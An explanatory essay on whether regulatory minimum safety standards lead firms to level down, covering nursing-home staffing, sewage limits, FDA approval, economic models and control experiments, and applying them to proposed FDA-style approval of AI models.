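# Do minimum safety standards become targets? Evidence from regulated industries and what it means for AI approval

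## What a minimum safety standard is, and how it could become a target

A minimum safety standard is a level of safety, quality or evidence that a product must reach before its maker may sell it, or that a firm must maintain to stay in business. Regulators set such standards for medicines, cars, nursing homes, sewage works and much else, and the level they choose is called the bar. In the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, Congress defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard" for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment, so a manufacturer may build a safer car than the law requires.

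An old worry is that firms will not use that freedom, and that the least they may do will become the most they will do. People usually put this in terms of floors and ceilings. When the US government issued a staffing minimum for nursing homes in April 2024, Sam Brooks of the National Consumer Voice for Quality Long-Term Care, a patients' group, welcomed it but wanted to be sure that the minimum doesn't "become a ceiling", according to Modern Healthcare's *Nursing homes blast staffing final rule* (2024). This language is common among safety professionals too, but Pardy, a safety auditor, calls it a cliché in the opinion column *Compliance is the minimum or the “floor”*. He knows of no body of research showing that firms do better on safety when they treat the law as a mere minimum than when they treat compliance as the main way to prevent accidents.

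The question now matters for artificial intelligence too. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which AI models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before it goes on sale in the United States. The White House chief of staff then appeared to soften that position, and President Trump put off signing an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, the day of the ceremony (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). A lighter order followed in June. Hassett's idea had met resistance from the tech industry and other parts of the White House, according to CSIS's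 *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his early work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

### Three examples

Drug review is a form of approval regulation, in which nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged evidence about it and given permission. Medical devices go through a similar process. Under the 510(k) route, a maker has to show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one the agency has already allowed. Makers may test their software on historical data and need not show that patients do better. A maker that paid for a full clinical trial would receive the same permission. Fortune (2024) reported that the FDA had approved close to 1,000 devices with AI features, 97% of them by this route. Researchers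 writing in *Nature Medicine* found that 43% of the approved AI devices had no clinical validation data.

Other minimums apply every day a firm is open. California's nursing homes must provide 3.5 hours of direct care per patient per day, of which certified nurse assistants must provide 2.4. The California Department of Public Health's *AFL 19-16* (2019), a guidance letter to the homes, defines the figure as the hours caregivers actually worked in a day divided by the average number of patients, counted at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. A home with 100 patients therefore needs 350 hours. Auditors make unannounced visits and check selected days from the previous 90. The department fines a home $15,000 if it fell short on 5 to 49 percent of those days and $30,000 if it fell short on 50 percent or more, with no fine below 5 percent. The department also warns that the rule does not guarantee 3.5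 hours to any particular patient, since the figure is an average over the whole home.

(The example has to come from a state. The federal minimum that Brooks was talking about, 3.48 hours, did not last: Congress barred its enforcement until the end of September 2034, and the government repealed it in December 2025, as the Federal Register (2025) records.)

Emission limits are the simplest kind of minimum standard, because each sets a number that can be measured. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Secondary Treatment Regulation* (1984) limits the biochemical oxygen demand of water leaving an American sewage works to 30 milligrams per litre, averaged over 30 days. Biochemical oxygen demand is the oxygen that microbes use as they digest organic waste in the water, so a lower figure means cleaner water. The seven-day average may not exceed 45 milligrams per litre, and the works must also reduce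 the oxygen demand of the incoming sewage by at least 85 percent.

### Why a firm might stop at the bar

Exceeding a minimum safety standard costs money. If the 100-patient home goes from 3.5 hours of care per patient per day to 4, it has to pay for 50 more hours of care a day. It would need some reward for doing so, but the people who could provide one often cannot see the difference. The auditor checks only whether the home reached 3.5, so a home at 4 gets the same result as a home at 3.5. A hospital shopping for diagnostic software can easily learn whether the FDA authorized a product, but it is much harder to learn how well the product works on patients. Buyers who cannot tell a very safe product from a barely adequate one will not pay extra for it, so a firm that exceeds the standard has higher costs and the same income.

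A firm that falls below the minimum standard risks a fine or a ban, so improving safety up to the standard raises its profit. Any further safety improvement lowers its profit, which is therefore highest exactly at the standard. Economists have turned this reasoning into formal models. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, makes a related argument against government approval of AI models, predicting that labs would compete "less on technical merit and more on regulatory positioning". He gives no data for this, and he worries as much about political favour as about the level of the standard.

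The argument has several gaps. Under the same title of the U.S. Code, meeting a federal vehicle standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, so a court may still order a carmaker whose model passed every required test to pay an injured driver. A state may also demand higher performance than the federal standard requires from the vehicles it buys for itself, though it may not otherwise impose a different standard on an aspect of performance that the federal standard covers.

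Firms also have to allow for bad luck. Sewage varies with the weather and with what people pour down the drain. A sewage works that aimed for an average of exactly 30 would break its limit in about half of all months, so operators aim lower. A nursing home that wants to avoid a fine needs a similar margin, because staff sometimes call in sick. The result is over-compliance, meaning performance better than the rule requires, which can happen even if no one at the firm cares about safety for its own sake.

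A bigger gap in the argument is that it explains why a weak firm would improve to the minimum and stop, but not why a strong firm would get worse. A firm that was far above the minimum before the standard existed had some reason to be, such as customers who could tell the difference, fear of lawsuits, or the pride of the people in charge. The standard would have to weaken that reason before the firm would cut back, and it might. Customers who used to ask hard questions may settle for the certificate. A rival that only just passed can now advertise the same government approval at a lower price. Managers may come to treat the legal minimum as enough. These effects are all plausible, but none of them follows from the cost of safety alone.

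### Four effects under one slogan

People who say that the floor has become the ceiling may have any of four things in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

Bunching is an excess of firms or products at or just past the minimum standard, compared with a smooth distribution. For example, a spike between 3.5 and 3.6 hours in a plot of staffing at every nursing home in California would be bunching. Because the plot covers only one moment, it would not show whether the homes in the spike had come up from 3 hours or down from 4.

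Taken literally, the slogan means levelling down, which is a fall in performance among firms that were above the minimum before the regulator set it. How much levelling down is possible depends on how high the minimum is. KFF, a health policy research group, calculated that only 19% of US nursing facilities met the 2024 federal minimum for staffing, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Patient advocates say new nursing home staffing standards don’t go far enough* (2024). About four in five homes would have had to hire, and only the remaining fifth could have cut staff and still complied. When most of an industry already exceeds a standard, few firms have to improve and many could get worse without breaking the rule.

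Designing to the test means improving what a test measures without equally improving the safety it is meant to indicate. California's count of care hours includes the time a nurse spends assessing a resident for a standard data form, but leaves out cooking, laundry and housekeeping. A home below the 3.5-hour minimum could, in principle, dismiss cleaners and use their wages to hire nurse assistants, which would raise its count but leave the home dirtier. The California Department of Public Health prevents some cruder tricks. Auditors count hours worked rather than hours scheduled, and staff may not vouch for their own hours. Even a firm well above the minimum can design to the test if a good score is worth having.

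In the ratchet effect, firms hold back because good results today would bring a stricter requirement later. The sewage rules could create this incentive. Works that rely on trickling filters or treatment ponds, and cannot consistently get down to 30, may qualify for a looser limit of 45. But when the authority adjusts such a permit, it has to tighten the limit if the works' past performance shows that a stricter one is achievable. The regulation defines what a works can consistently achieve as the level that 95 percent of its 30-day averages stay under over at least two years, leaving out upsets and operating errors. If careful management brings that figure down from 44 to 36, the operator has given the authority evidence for a limit well below 45, which would remove most of the margin for a bad month. An operator who expects this may try less hard. The authority can respond, since the test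 is what the works could achieve with proper operation and maintenance, but it would need to recognise that the operator was deliberately holding back.

### Three firms and a bar at 5

A small example shows why these effects should be treated separately. Three firms have safety levels of 2, 5 and 8, where higher is safer, and a regulator sets the minimum at 5.

| | Weak firm | Middle firm | Best firm | Average |
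| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the bar | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Only the weak firm moves | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| The best firm also drops to the bar | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If only the weak firm moves, the average rises from 5 to 6 and nobody is worse off on safety. If the best firm also drops to 5, the average returns to 5. Firms bunch at 5 in both cases, with two there in the first and all three in the second. A researcher who sees the firms only afterwards therefore can't conclude from bunching alone that the standard did harm, because the bunched firms may all have been less safe before.

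The plain average also ignores how much each firm sells and how many accidents each safety level prevents. Suppose the best firm makes 60 percent of all sales and the other two make 20 percent each. The average safety of a product sold was then 6.2 before the bar. It rises to 6.8 if only the weak firm moves, but falls to 5 if the best firm also drops to the bar. Yet if products at level 2 cause most of the accidents and the step from 5 to 8 prevents few, the public may be better off with three firms at 5 than with firms at 2, 5 and 8. Designing to the test can also make the recorded average too high. If the weak firm scores 5 on the test but its true level is only 3, and the best firm stays at 8, the regulator's records show a plain average of 6 when the real one is about 5.3.

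Telling the cases apart requires comparing the firms' safety levels with what they would have been without the standard, not with what they were before it. Suppose the industry was improving anyway, and without the standard the three firms would have reached 4, 5 and 9, an average of 6. With the standard, they reach 5, 5 and 8, which also average 6. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the standard raised the average by one point, when it had no effect on the average. Compared with having no standard, the weakest firm's level is one point higher and the best firm's is one point lower. Strictly, this is not levelling down, because the best firm's level never fell, but its customers are still worse off than they would have been without the standard.

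Researchers cannot observe how a regulated industry would have behaved without the rule, so the nearest substitute is a group of similar firms that the rule did not cover, perhaps in a neighbouring state, over the same years. They also need to track each firm separately, because three firms with safety scores of 2, 5 and 8 have the same average as three firms that all score 5. If firms that were above the minimum before the rule decline afterwards, and similar firms outside the rule do not, that is good evidence of levelling down. Where a rule has covered a whole industry for decades, there may be no comparison group, and researchers have to rely on weaker evidence such as bunching.

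## What economic models predict

In the simplest economic model of a minimum standard, one firm chooses a level of effort, e, and its product turns out exactly that safe. Each unit of effort earns the firm b, perhaps because customers pay more for a safer product or because fewer of them sue. Effort costs e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. The firm's profit is

be − e²/2

One more unit of effort adds b to income and about e to costs, so profit is highest where e = b.

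Now suppose a regulator sets a bar at 5. A firm with b = 8 stays at 8, because dropping to 5 would cut its profit from 32 to 27.5. A firm with b = 3 would prefer to stay at 3, but the law forbids that. It moves up to 5 and no further, because its profit falls with every step above 3. Each firm that stays in business therefore chooses b or the bar, whichever is higher. The model predicts that some firms will rise to the bar and bunch there, but that none will drop to it.

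Some firms will close instead. The firm with b = 3 still makes 2.5 at the bar, down from 4.5, but a firm with b = 2 would lose money there. In general, a firm survives only if b is at least half the bar. If b varies evenly across an industry from 0 to 10, a bar at 5 leaves the top half of firms unchanged, brings a quarter up to exactly 5 and closes the remaining quarter. A third of the survivors are then exactly at the bar, which would appear as a large spike in a graph even though no firm has become less safe.

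In this model, a good firm gets worse only if the minimum standard lowers b. If customers stop paying extra for safety once every product carries the same certificate, b might fall from 8 to 6, and effort would fall with it. A loss of motivation among the firm's staff, which laboratory experiments have looked for, would also lower b. The model doesn't predict whether either of these happens, because the modeller chooses the value of b.

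### How far below a limit to aim

Unlike that firm, a sewage works does not control its results exactly, so its operator has to aim below the limit. How far below depends on how much the results vary and how often the operator is willing to be found in violation.

Suppose the monthly figures follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is a natural choice for pollution, which cannot fall below zero but occasionally shoots up. Call the limit L, the median month M, and the standard deviation of the logarithm σ. On a bell curve, 1 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. An operator who accepts a 1 percent chance of a breach in any month must therefore keep the logarithm of M at least 2.33σ below the logarithm of L, which gives

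M = L / exp(2.33σ)

With a limit of 30 milligrams per litre and σ = 0.3, a typical bad month is about a third worse than the median, and the operator aims for about 15, over-complying by a factor of two. With σ = 0.7, a typical bad month is twice the median, and the operator aims for about 6, over-complying by a factor of five. Operators may want a wider margin, since a 1 percent risk each month means an 11 percent chance of at least one breach in a year if the months are independent.

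In this model, a limit of 30 affects even a plant running at 15. If the regulator cut the limit to 20, the operator would cut its target from 15 to 10. The formula also implies that better equipment could lead to more pollution. A plant that reduced its σ from 0.7 to 0.3 could let its median rise from 6 to 15 without breaking the limit any more often, and its average discharge would roughly double. Pollution records can partly test the model, because if it is right, margins should be wider at plants whose results vary more.

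### Adding a competitor

A firm with rivals also has to consider how they will respond to the standard. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied two firms that choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. Higher quality means higher fixed costs, such as research. Without regulation, the firms deliberately choose different qualities because similar products would start a price war. One firm sells a better product at a higher price than the other.

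In Ronnen's model, a minimum standard set between the two firms' quality levels forces the weaker firm to improve. This makes the products more alike and price competition stronger. The better firm already meets the standard, but it raises its quality further to set its product apart, rather than dropping towards the minimum. It only partly restores the gap, so prices fall relative to quality and all consumers gain, including those who were already buying something better than the minimum. The result concerns quality in general, but safety products are given in the abstract as a case where the argument for a minimum is stronger, because their benefits reach people other than the buyer.

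This favorable result depends on costs. Crampes and Hollander (1995) considered the case where better quality makes each unit more expensive to produce, as stronger steel does in a car. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, explain that the standard's effect then depends on whether it narrows the gap between the two products. If improving its product raises the better firm's unit costs much more than the weaker firm's, the gap narrows and the standard tends to do good. If not, the gap may widen, and the standard can do more harm than good overall. The better firm loses profit, and buyers who care little about quality face price increases larger than the improvement is worth to them.

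It also matters what the firms compete on. In Valletti (2000), *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, and a mild minimum always reduces total welfare. Napel and Oldehaver give formulas for a simple version of this market. On a scale where the two unregulated firms choose qualities of 12.6 and 4.5, a bar at 6 brings the weaker firm to exactly 6, while the better firm edges up to about 12.7. Above roughly 9.3 the weaker firm can no longer make a profit. Both firms earn less under any bar that binds, and their losses outweigh what consumers gain. So a standard can be bad for the economy in a model where nobody lowers quality at all. (The welfare total counts only the firms and their customers. Someone hit by another person's badly made car isn't in it.)

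*The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003) describes a market in which levelling down does occur. Two firms sell products that differ in quality and in brand or design, and each consumer prefers one brand or design. One firm can improve quality more cheaply than the other. When a regulator sets a minimum standard between their two quality levels, the lower-quality firm raises its quality to meet the standard and the higher-quality firm lowers its quality.

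Higher quality is a fixed cost, so it is most profitable for a firm with many customers. As the weaker firm improves, it takes customers from the better one, which then has fewer sales over which to recover that cost. Brand loyalty already protects both firms from a price war, so the better firm has less need to improve to avoid one.

A minimum standard can lower quality by a large amount. Suppose brand loyalty is fairly weak (0.25 in Garella's units) and quality costs the weaker firm twice as much as the better one. Without regulation, the formulas give a quality of 56 for the better firm and 6 for the weaker one (all qualities here are multiplied by 100 for readability), and the better firm has 83 percent of the market. A minimum standard of 15 lowers the better firm's quality to 48 and its market share to 72 percent. The average quality of a product sold falls from 47 to 39, even though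 the simple average of the two firms' qualities rises slightly. With stronger brand loyalty, the better firm gives up much less and average quality rises.

Even a minimum standard below both firms' existing quality can change the quality they offer if consumers are unsure what they are buying. In one of Garella's examples, a low minimum assures consumers that an unfamiliar newcomer's product can't be very bad. They expect more of the newcomer, and the established firm lowers its quality. In another, consumers are unsure about both firms, and a similar minimum leads both to raise their quality.

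The predictions become even less clear with a third firm. Garella notes that Scarpa found similar results in 1998 with three firms. Pezzino, an economist at the University of Manchester, found that a minimum standard raises average quality when three firms compete on quantity. This contrasts with earlier work on price competition among more than two firms.

How well these models apply to safety depends on whether buyers can judge it. In Ronnen's model, buyers can tell which product is better, so the better firm can set itself apart from its rival by raising quality. Where buyers can't tell, as with hospitals choosing diagnostic software, a firm gains little by making a better product than its rivals. Garella's mechanism is also weaker there, because a rival's improvement takes no customers from the better firm if buyers don't notice it.

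### When the applicant designs the test

Approval regulation raises a different problem, because the regulator usually judges evidence that the applicant produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an applicant can gain from choosing the test, even if it must report every result honestly and the regulator fully understands its strategy.

Their example is a prosecutor and a judge, but it applies directly to a company and a regulator. Before any testing, both think a product has a 30 percent chance of being safe. The regulator will approve the product if the evidence raises that chance to at least 50 percent. The company wants approval whether or not the product is safe. If it ran a perfect test, it would win approval 30 percent of the time.

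The company can win approval more often with a less accurate test. Suppose a test passes every safe product but also three in seven unsafe ones, as a short trial might if some harms take years to appear. Out of 1,000 products, 300 are safe and all of them pass. Of the 700 unsafe ones, 300 also pass. A product that passes therefore has exactly a 50 percent chance of being safe. Given that evidence, the regulator follows its own rule by approving it, and the company wins approval 60 percent of the time.

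A higher bar forces the company to run a more revealing test. With a 90 percent bar, a pass is convincing enough only if no more than about 33 of the 700 unsafe products pass.

| Belief needed for approval | Products approved, out of 1,000 | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 75% | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 90% | 333 | 300 | 33 |
| Certainty | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The chance of approval is the starting belief divided by the bar, so it is 60 percent at a bar of 50 percent and a third at a bar of 90 percent. In every row, the regulator's belief on approval equals the bar. If it were any higher, the company could let a few more unsafe products through and still win approval. The strength of evidence therefore bunches at the bar, even though the products themselves don't change. If the starting belief were above the bar, the company would have no reason to test.

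If tests were free, the regulator should demand certainty on these numbers, since a stricter bar would keep out more unsafe products and never lose a safe one. In *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), the applicant pays for research as it goes, and the results raise or lower everyone's belief that the product is safe. The applicant stops and applies when that belief reaches the bar. If the results are bad enough, it gives up because continuing would cost more than its remaining chance of approval is worth, and it gives up sooner when the bar is higher.

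Suppose that a company facing a 50 percent bar gives up once the belief that its product is safe falls to 10 percent. Out of 1,000 products that start at 30 percent, the regulator approves 500, of which 250 are safe, and the company abandons 500, of which 50 are safe. With the bar at 90 percent, suppose the company gives up at 20 percent. The regulator then approves only about 143 products, of which 129 are safe, and the company abandons 171 safe ones. The stricter bar keeps nearly all the unsafe products off the market, but it also keeps out more than half of the safe ones.

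Henry and Ottaviani use the model to compare three kinds of approval regime, which roughly follow the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, a drug company could decide when to stop testing and offer its drug to doctors and patients, who could only accept or reject it. In the model, the company stops as soon as the evidence is just strong enough to make the drug worth trying. A 1938 law, passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people, required companies to submit safety data before marketing, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. A regulator in this position keeps asking for more evidence because the company pays for the research, and companies abandon more drugs as a result. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law helped turn the FDA into an agency that can commit to a standard before research begins. A regulator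 that can commit will choose a lower standard than one that can't, because it wants companies to continue their research. In the model, both the company and the regulator prefer this to having the regulator decide as it goes.

However, Henry and Ottaviani find that committing to a bar is sometimes worse for society than letting the company decide when to stop testing. This happens when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, even though the company lets more bad products through.

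In both models, approval is worth the same to the company however strong the evidence behind it. The prediction that companies will do only the minimum depends largely on this assumption. A drug company that needs to persuade doctors to prescribe its drug or insurers to pay for it has a reason to run a larger trial than the FDA requires, while a device maker whose customers ask only whether the FDA has authorized the product has no such reason. Drug approval records can show whether companies go further than they have to.

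### When good results raise the bar

The ratchet effect can arise when a firm deals with the same regulator for years. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models it as a trade-off between a reward for good results now and a harder target later.

The firm with profit be − e²/2 shows how this can go wrong. Let b be 5 and let the firm operate for two years. With no rule, it would choose a safety level of 5 in both. Suppose a regulator who wants steady improvement announces that next year's minimum will be 20 percent above whatever the firm achieves this year. If the firm chooses 5 in the first year, it must reach 6 in the second, and its total profit is 24.5. If it chooses 4.5 instead, it must reach only 5.4 in the second year, and its total profit is 24.8. Its average safety level is then 4.95, slightly lower than with no rule. A fixed minimum of 5.4 would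 have produced 5.4 in both years.

This effect is weaker when the standard depends on a whole industry's results, because one firm's restraint then makes little difference. Competition can also weaken it. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied workers whose employers might respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers in their experiment held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and introducing competition nearly eliminated the effect. Firms usually can't switch to another safety regulator, so the results without competition seem the closer match. But regulated firms compete with each other, and one that can meet a higher standard more cheaply than its rivals may want to show that it is achievable.

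### A model of AI regulation

AI products are often built by at least two companies. One develops a general-purpose model, and another, the specialist, adapts it to a particular use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum standard for one or both companies.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety standard for each company. The two companies, a developer and a specialist, then agree how to split the revenue. The developer builds the AI model to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise before the product goes on sale. Each company pays for its own contribution, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

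Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. If the companies share revenue equally and there is no rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Now suppose the regulator imposes a minimum of 0.49, slightly below that level, on the specialist alone. The developer contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever it receives. The specialist does all the work because it still makes a tiny profit, but it stops at the minimum, so final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

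| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without the rule, if the developer had contributed nothing, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer's profit would have dropped to 0.125. The rule guarantees that someone else will make up most of the difference.

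A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but a lower minimum can reduce safety by more. If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 cuts safety by about a quarter. With a minimum below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before, and a minimum above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of minimums reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, provided neither takes all of it. The range is wider when the developer gets a larger share.

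The last row of the table shows why regulating both companies can help. Safety doubles, and each company earns more than it did without any rule. The companies would not reach this outcome on their own. If the developer voluntarily went to 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25 and keep the savings, leaving the developer with a profit of 0.125. The developer expects this, so it doesn't go to 0.5. A minimum standard for each company works like an enforceable promise to the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason firms sometimes ask for regulation.

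They also simulated a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, with three specialists serving different markets. A minimum safety standard for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three markets and reduced total safety. Adding a standard for the developer avoided this.

This economic model predicts levelling down, since products that were above the minimum standard drop to it, but no data support the prediction. The model has a single developer with no rivals, and it assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that customers pay for safety. A real developer sells the same AI model to many specialists. If a rule covers only a few of them, cutting back on safety would lose revenue from all the rest, so the developer would have much less reason to do it. The argument is strongest when a developer earns most of its money in regulated uses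 and can count on its customers to do the safety work it leaves undone.

### Liability above the bar

In many industries, fear of being sued is one of the main reasons firms do better than the minimum. Most US courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself but, as under the federal vehicle law, compliance is not a full defence. A jury may decide that a careful firm would have done more, even if the defendant met every standard.

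In the simple model, making compliance a full defence can lead a firm to do less. Suppose that, for the firm with b = 8, 4 of the 8 comes from customers and the other 4 from avoiding damages. With a bar at 5 and ordinary liability, the firm chooses 8. If meeting the bar protects it from all lawsuits, each unit of effort beyond 5 earns only the 4 from customers but costs more than 5, so the firm drops to 5. It does so because the law has removed half of its incentive to exceed the bar, not because it has lost motivation or fooled a regulator.

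The height of the bar matters a great deal. If the regulator had set it at 8, the same firm would have stayed at 8 with or without the defence. A full defence also gives weak firms a strong reason to reach the bar, because doing so removes all their exposure to damages. Lawmakers whose AI bills offer developers legal protection are therefore relying heavily on the bar being high enough.

Liability also has weaknesses. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a small firm from risking a very large accident. Victims also have to show who harmed them, which may be hard if the harm appears years later or if several companies helped make the product. Where lawsuits are unlikely to succeed, b is already fairly low, so a full defence for firms that comply would remove little deterrence.

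## Laboratory experiments on imposed minimums

In the simple model, a firm above the bar stays there as long as b, its reward for each unit of effort, doesn't change. Resentment, for example, might lower b, so that people who would have done good work unprompted do less of it once someone orders them to do a minimum. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), and many later experiments copy or adapt their design.

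In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, two anonymous players play a game once. One of them, the agent, starts with 120 units of money, and the other, the principal, starts with none. The agent chooses how many units to transfer, and the principal receives double. An agent who transfers 40 leaves both players with 80, while an agent who cares only about money transfers nothing. Before the agent chooses, the principal can impose a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the game. Each agent had to state a transfer for both cases, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's choices with and without the minimum.

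Most agents gave less when a minimum was imposed. If they had behaved like the firm in the model, the minimum would have raised the transfers of the least generous agents and changed nothing else. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) gives the original figures. A minimum of 5 cut the average transfer from 25.1 to 12.2, and the share of agents who transferred 5 or less rose from about 20% to about 50%. A minimum of 10 cut the average from 23 to 17.5.

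After the agent's transfer was doubled, a principal who imposed a minimum of 5 received about 24 units instead of 50, and one who imposed 10 received 35 instead of 46. The lower minimum did more damage because a higher one forces more out of agents who would otherwise give little. Falk and Kosfeld suggested that control may benefit principals only when they can enforce a high minimum. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

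This is levelling down on a small scale. The evidence is cleaner than any we can get from industry, because the experimenters know what each agent would have given without the minimum.

### The replications

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the size of the effect. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the game with a minimum of 10. Some agents again gave less under control, but principals did not lose more from this than they gained from the minimum, and most principals chose to impose it. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four more times with 476 subjects, using the low and medium minimums. The results largely confirmed that control has a hidden cost, but it was usually too small to make control ineffective.

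Schnedler and Vadovic (2007) measured the two opposing effects separately in *Legitimacy of Control*. In their repetition at the University of Mannheim, 37% of agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum of 10, and 18% cut their transfer by 10 units or more. Forcing the low givers up to the minimum raised the average transfer by 8.3 units, but the agents' other reactions reduced it by 6.9. The net gain of 1.4 was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

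Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Kessler and Leider point out that one apparent failure to replicate, by Hagemann in 2007, had only 30 agents in each treatment. The average transfer fell by 5.3 units under control, close to the 5.5 in the original, but the sample was probably too small for the drop to be statistically significant.

Another part of the explanation is how generous the subjects were to begin with. In a close copy of the original game with a minimum of 4, Kessler and Leider found that control lowered the average transfer only from 16.4 to 14.9, not a significant change. Their students gave much less than Falk and Kosfeld's even when nobody controlled them, so they had less to withdraw. When pairs could first make a non-binding agreement to transfer 40, they gave more. Control then lowered the average transfer from 29.3 to 23.6 among pairs that made the agreement,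 but raised transfers among pairs that did not. Kessler and Leider conclude that control makes the principal worse off only if the minimum is weak and voluntary effort is high. The equivalent in regulation would be a low minimum standard in an industry that already far exceeds it.

In the four repetitions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their subjects the original study's questionnaire, which asked how motivated they would be in imaginary workplaces. The answers resembled the original ones, even though behaviour in the game did not. The researchers then had 228 more subjects play the game for a flat fee, so that no decision cost anyone money, and the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to resent control more when acting on their resentment costs them no money. A manager may sincerely tell an interviewer that regulation kills motivation and still not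 give up any profit over it.

### Who imposes the minimum, and why

Schnedler and Vadovic suspected that agents would object less to a minimum that seemed legitimate, and tested this by changing the game in two ways. In one version, there was a 50% chance that a computer would replace the agent and transfer as little as the rules allowed. The principal set the minimum without knowing whether the agent was human, so a human agent had no reason to take it personally. In the other version, the principal started with 20 units and the agent with 110, and the agent could take from the principal as well as give. The minimum banned taking. The possible payoffs were the same as in the ordinary game, but the minimum now protected something the principal already had.

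| | Ordinary game | Computer may replace the agent | Minimum bans taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents who gave less under control | 37% | 9% | 11% |
| Average change beyond the forced increase | −6.9 | −2.1 | +6.1 |
| Principals who imposed the minimum | 23 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 32 of 36 |

(One agent who gave nothing when free and the maximum when controlled accounts for the positive figure in the last column. Without that person it turns negative, but the hidden cost is still significantly smaller than in the ordinary game.)

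Schnedler and Vadovic explain the results by guilt. An agent who feels guilty about disappointing people gives what he thinks the principal expects. A principal who demands 10 units seems to expect little more than 10, so the agent can give 10 without feeling guilty. If the principal has another reason to set a minimum, such as guarding against a computer that would otherwise give nothing, the agent can infer less from it about what she expects of him.

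Kessler and Leider varied who the minimum applied to and who agreed to it. In their main experiment, 464 students played 20 rounds with randomly chosen partners and took both roles. In one version, a player decided whether to impose the minimum before learning who would be the agent, and so might be bound by it. Among pairs that had agreed to a transfer of 40, the average transfer was 27.3 when that player declined the minimum and 25.0 when the player imposed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another version, the minimum applied only if both players asked for it. Agents gave 22.2 on average when their partner had asked for it and 19.8 when their partner had not.

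That last comparison overstates the benefit of consent. The 19.8 is low partly because agents who wanted a minimum seem to have punished partners who didn't. Requiring consent stopped the minimum from backfiring, but pairs in which neither player asked for one still gave more, averaging 27.0.

People also reacted very differently to being controlled. Kessler and Leider found that agents who seldom imposed the minimum when they were principals cut their own transfers by about 6 units when someone imposed it on them. Those who imposed it at least two-thirds of the time hardly reacted. Among pairs with an agreement in the ordinary version, principals asked for the minimum more often in the last five rounds than in the first five, even though it was costing them money.

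### One minimum for everybody

Regulators usually set one minimum for a whole industry, and an experiment in Beijing comes closer to that. Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*, put 144 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student put into a common pot paid 0.6 tokens to every group member. The group received 2.4 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.6, so a selfish student would contribute nothing. Each student decided how much to contribute once with no minimum and once with a minimum that applied to everyone, which was 2 tokens for half the students and 7 for the rest.

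| Average contribution | No minimum | With the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum of 2: all students | 7.58 | 7.69 |
| Those who gave more than 2 when free | 10.76 | 9.10 |
| Those who gave 2 or less when free | 0.36 | 4.50 |
| Minimum of 7: all students | 8.44 | 10.92 |
| Those who gave more than 7 when free | 12.40 | 12.00 |
| Those who gave 7 or less when free | 2.90 | 9.40 |

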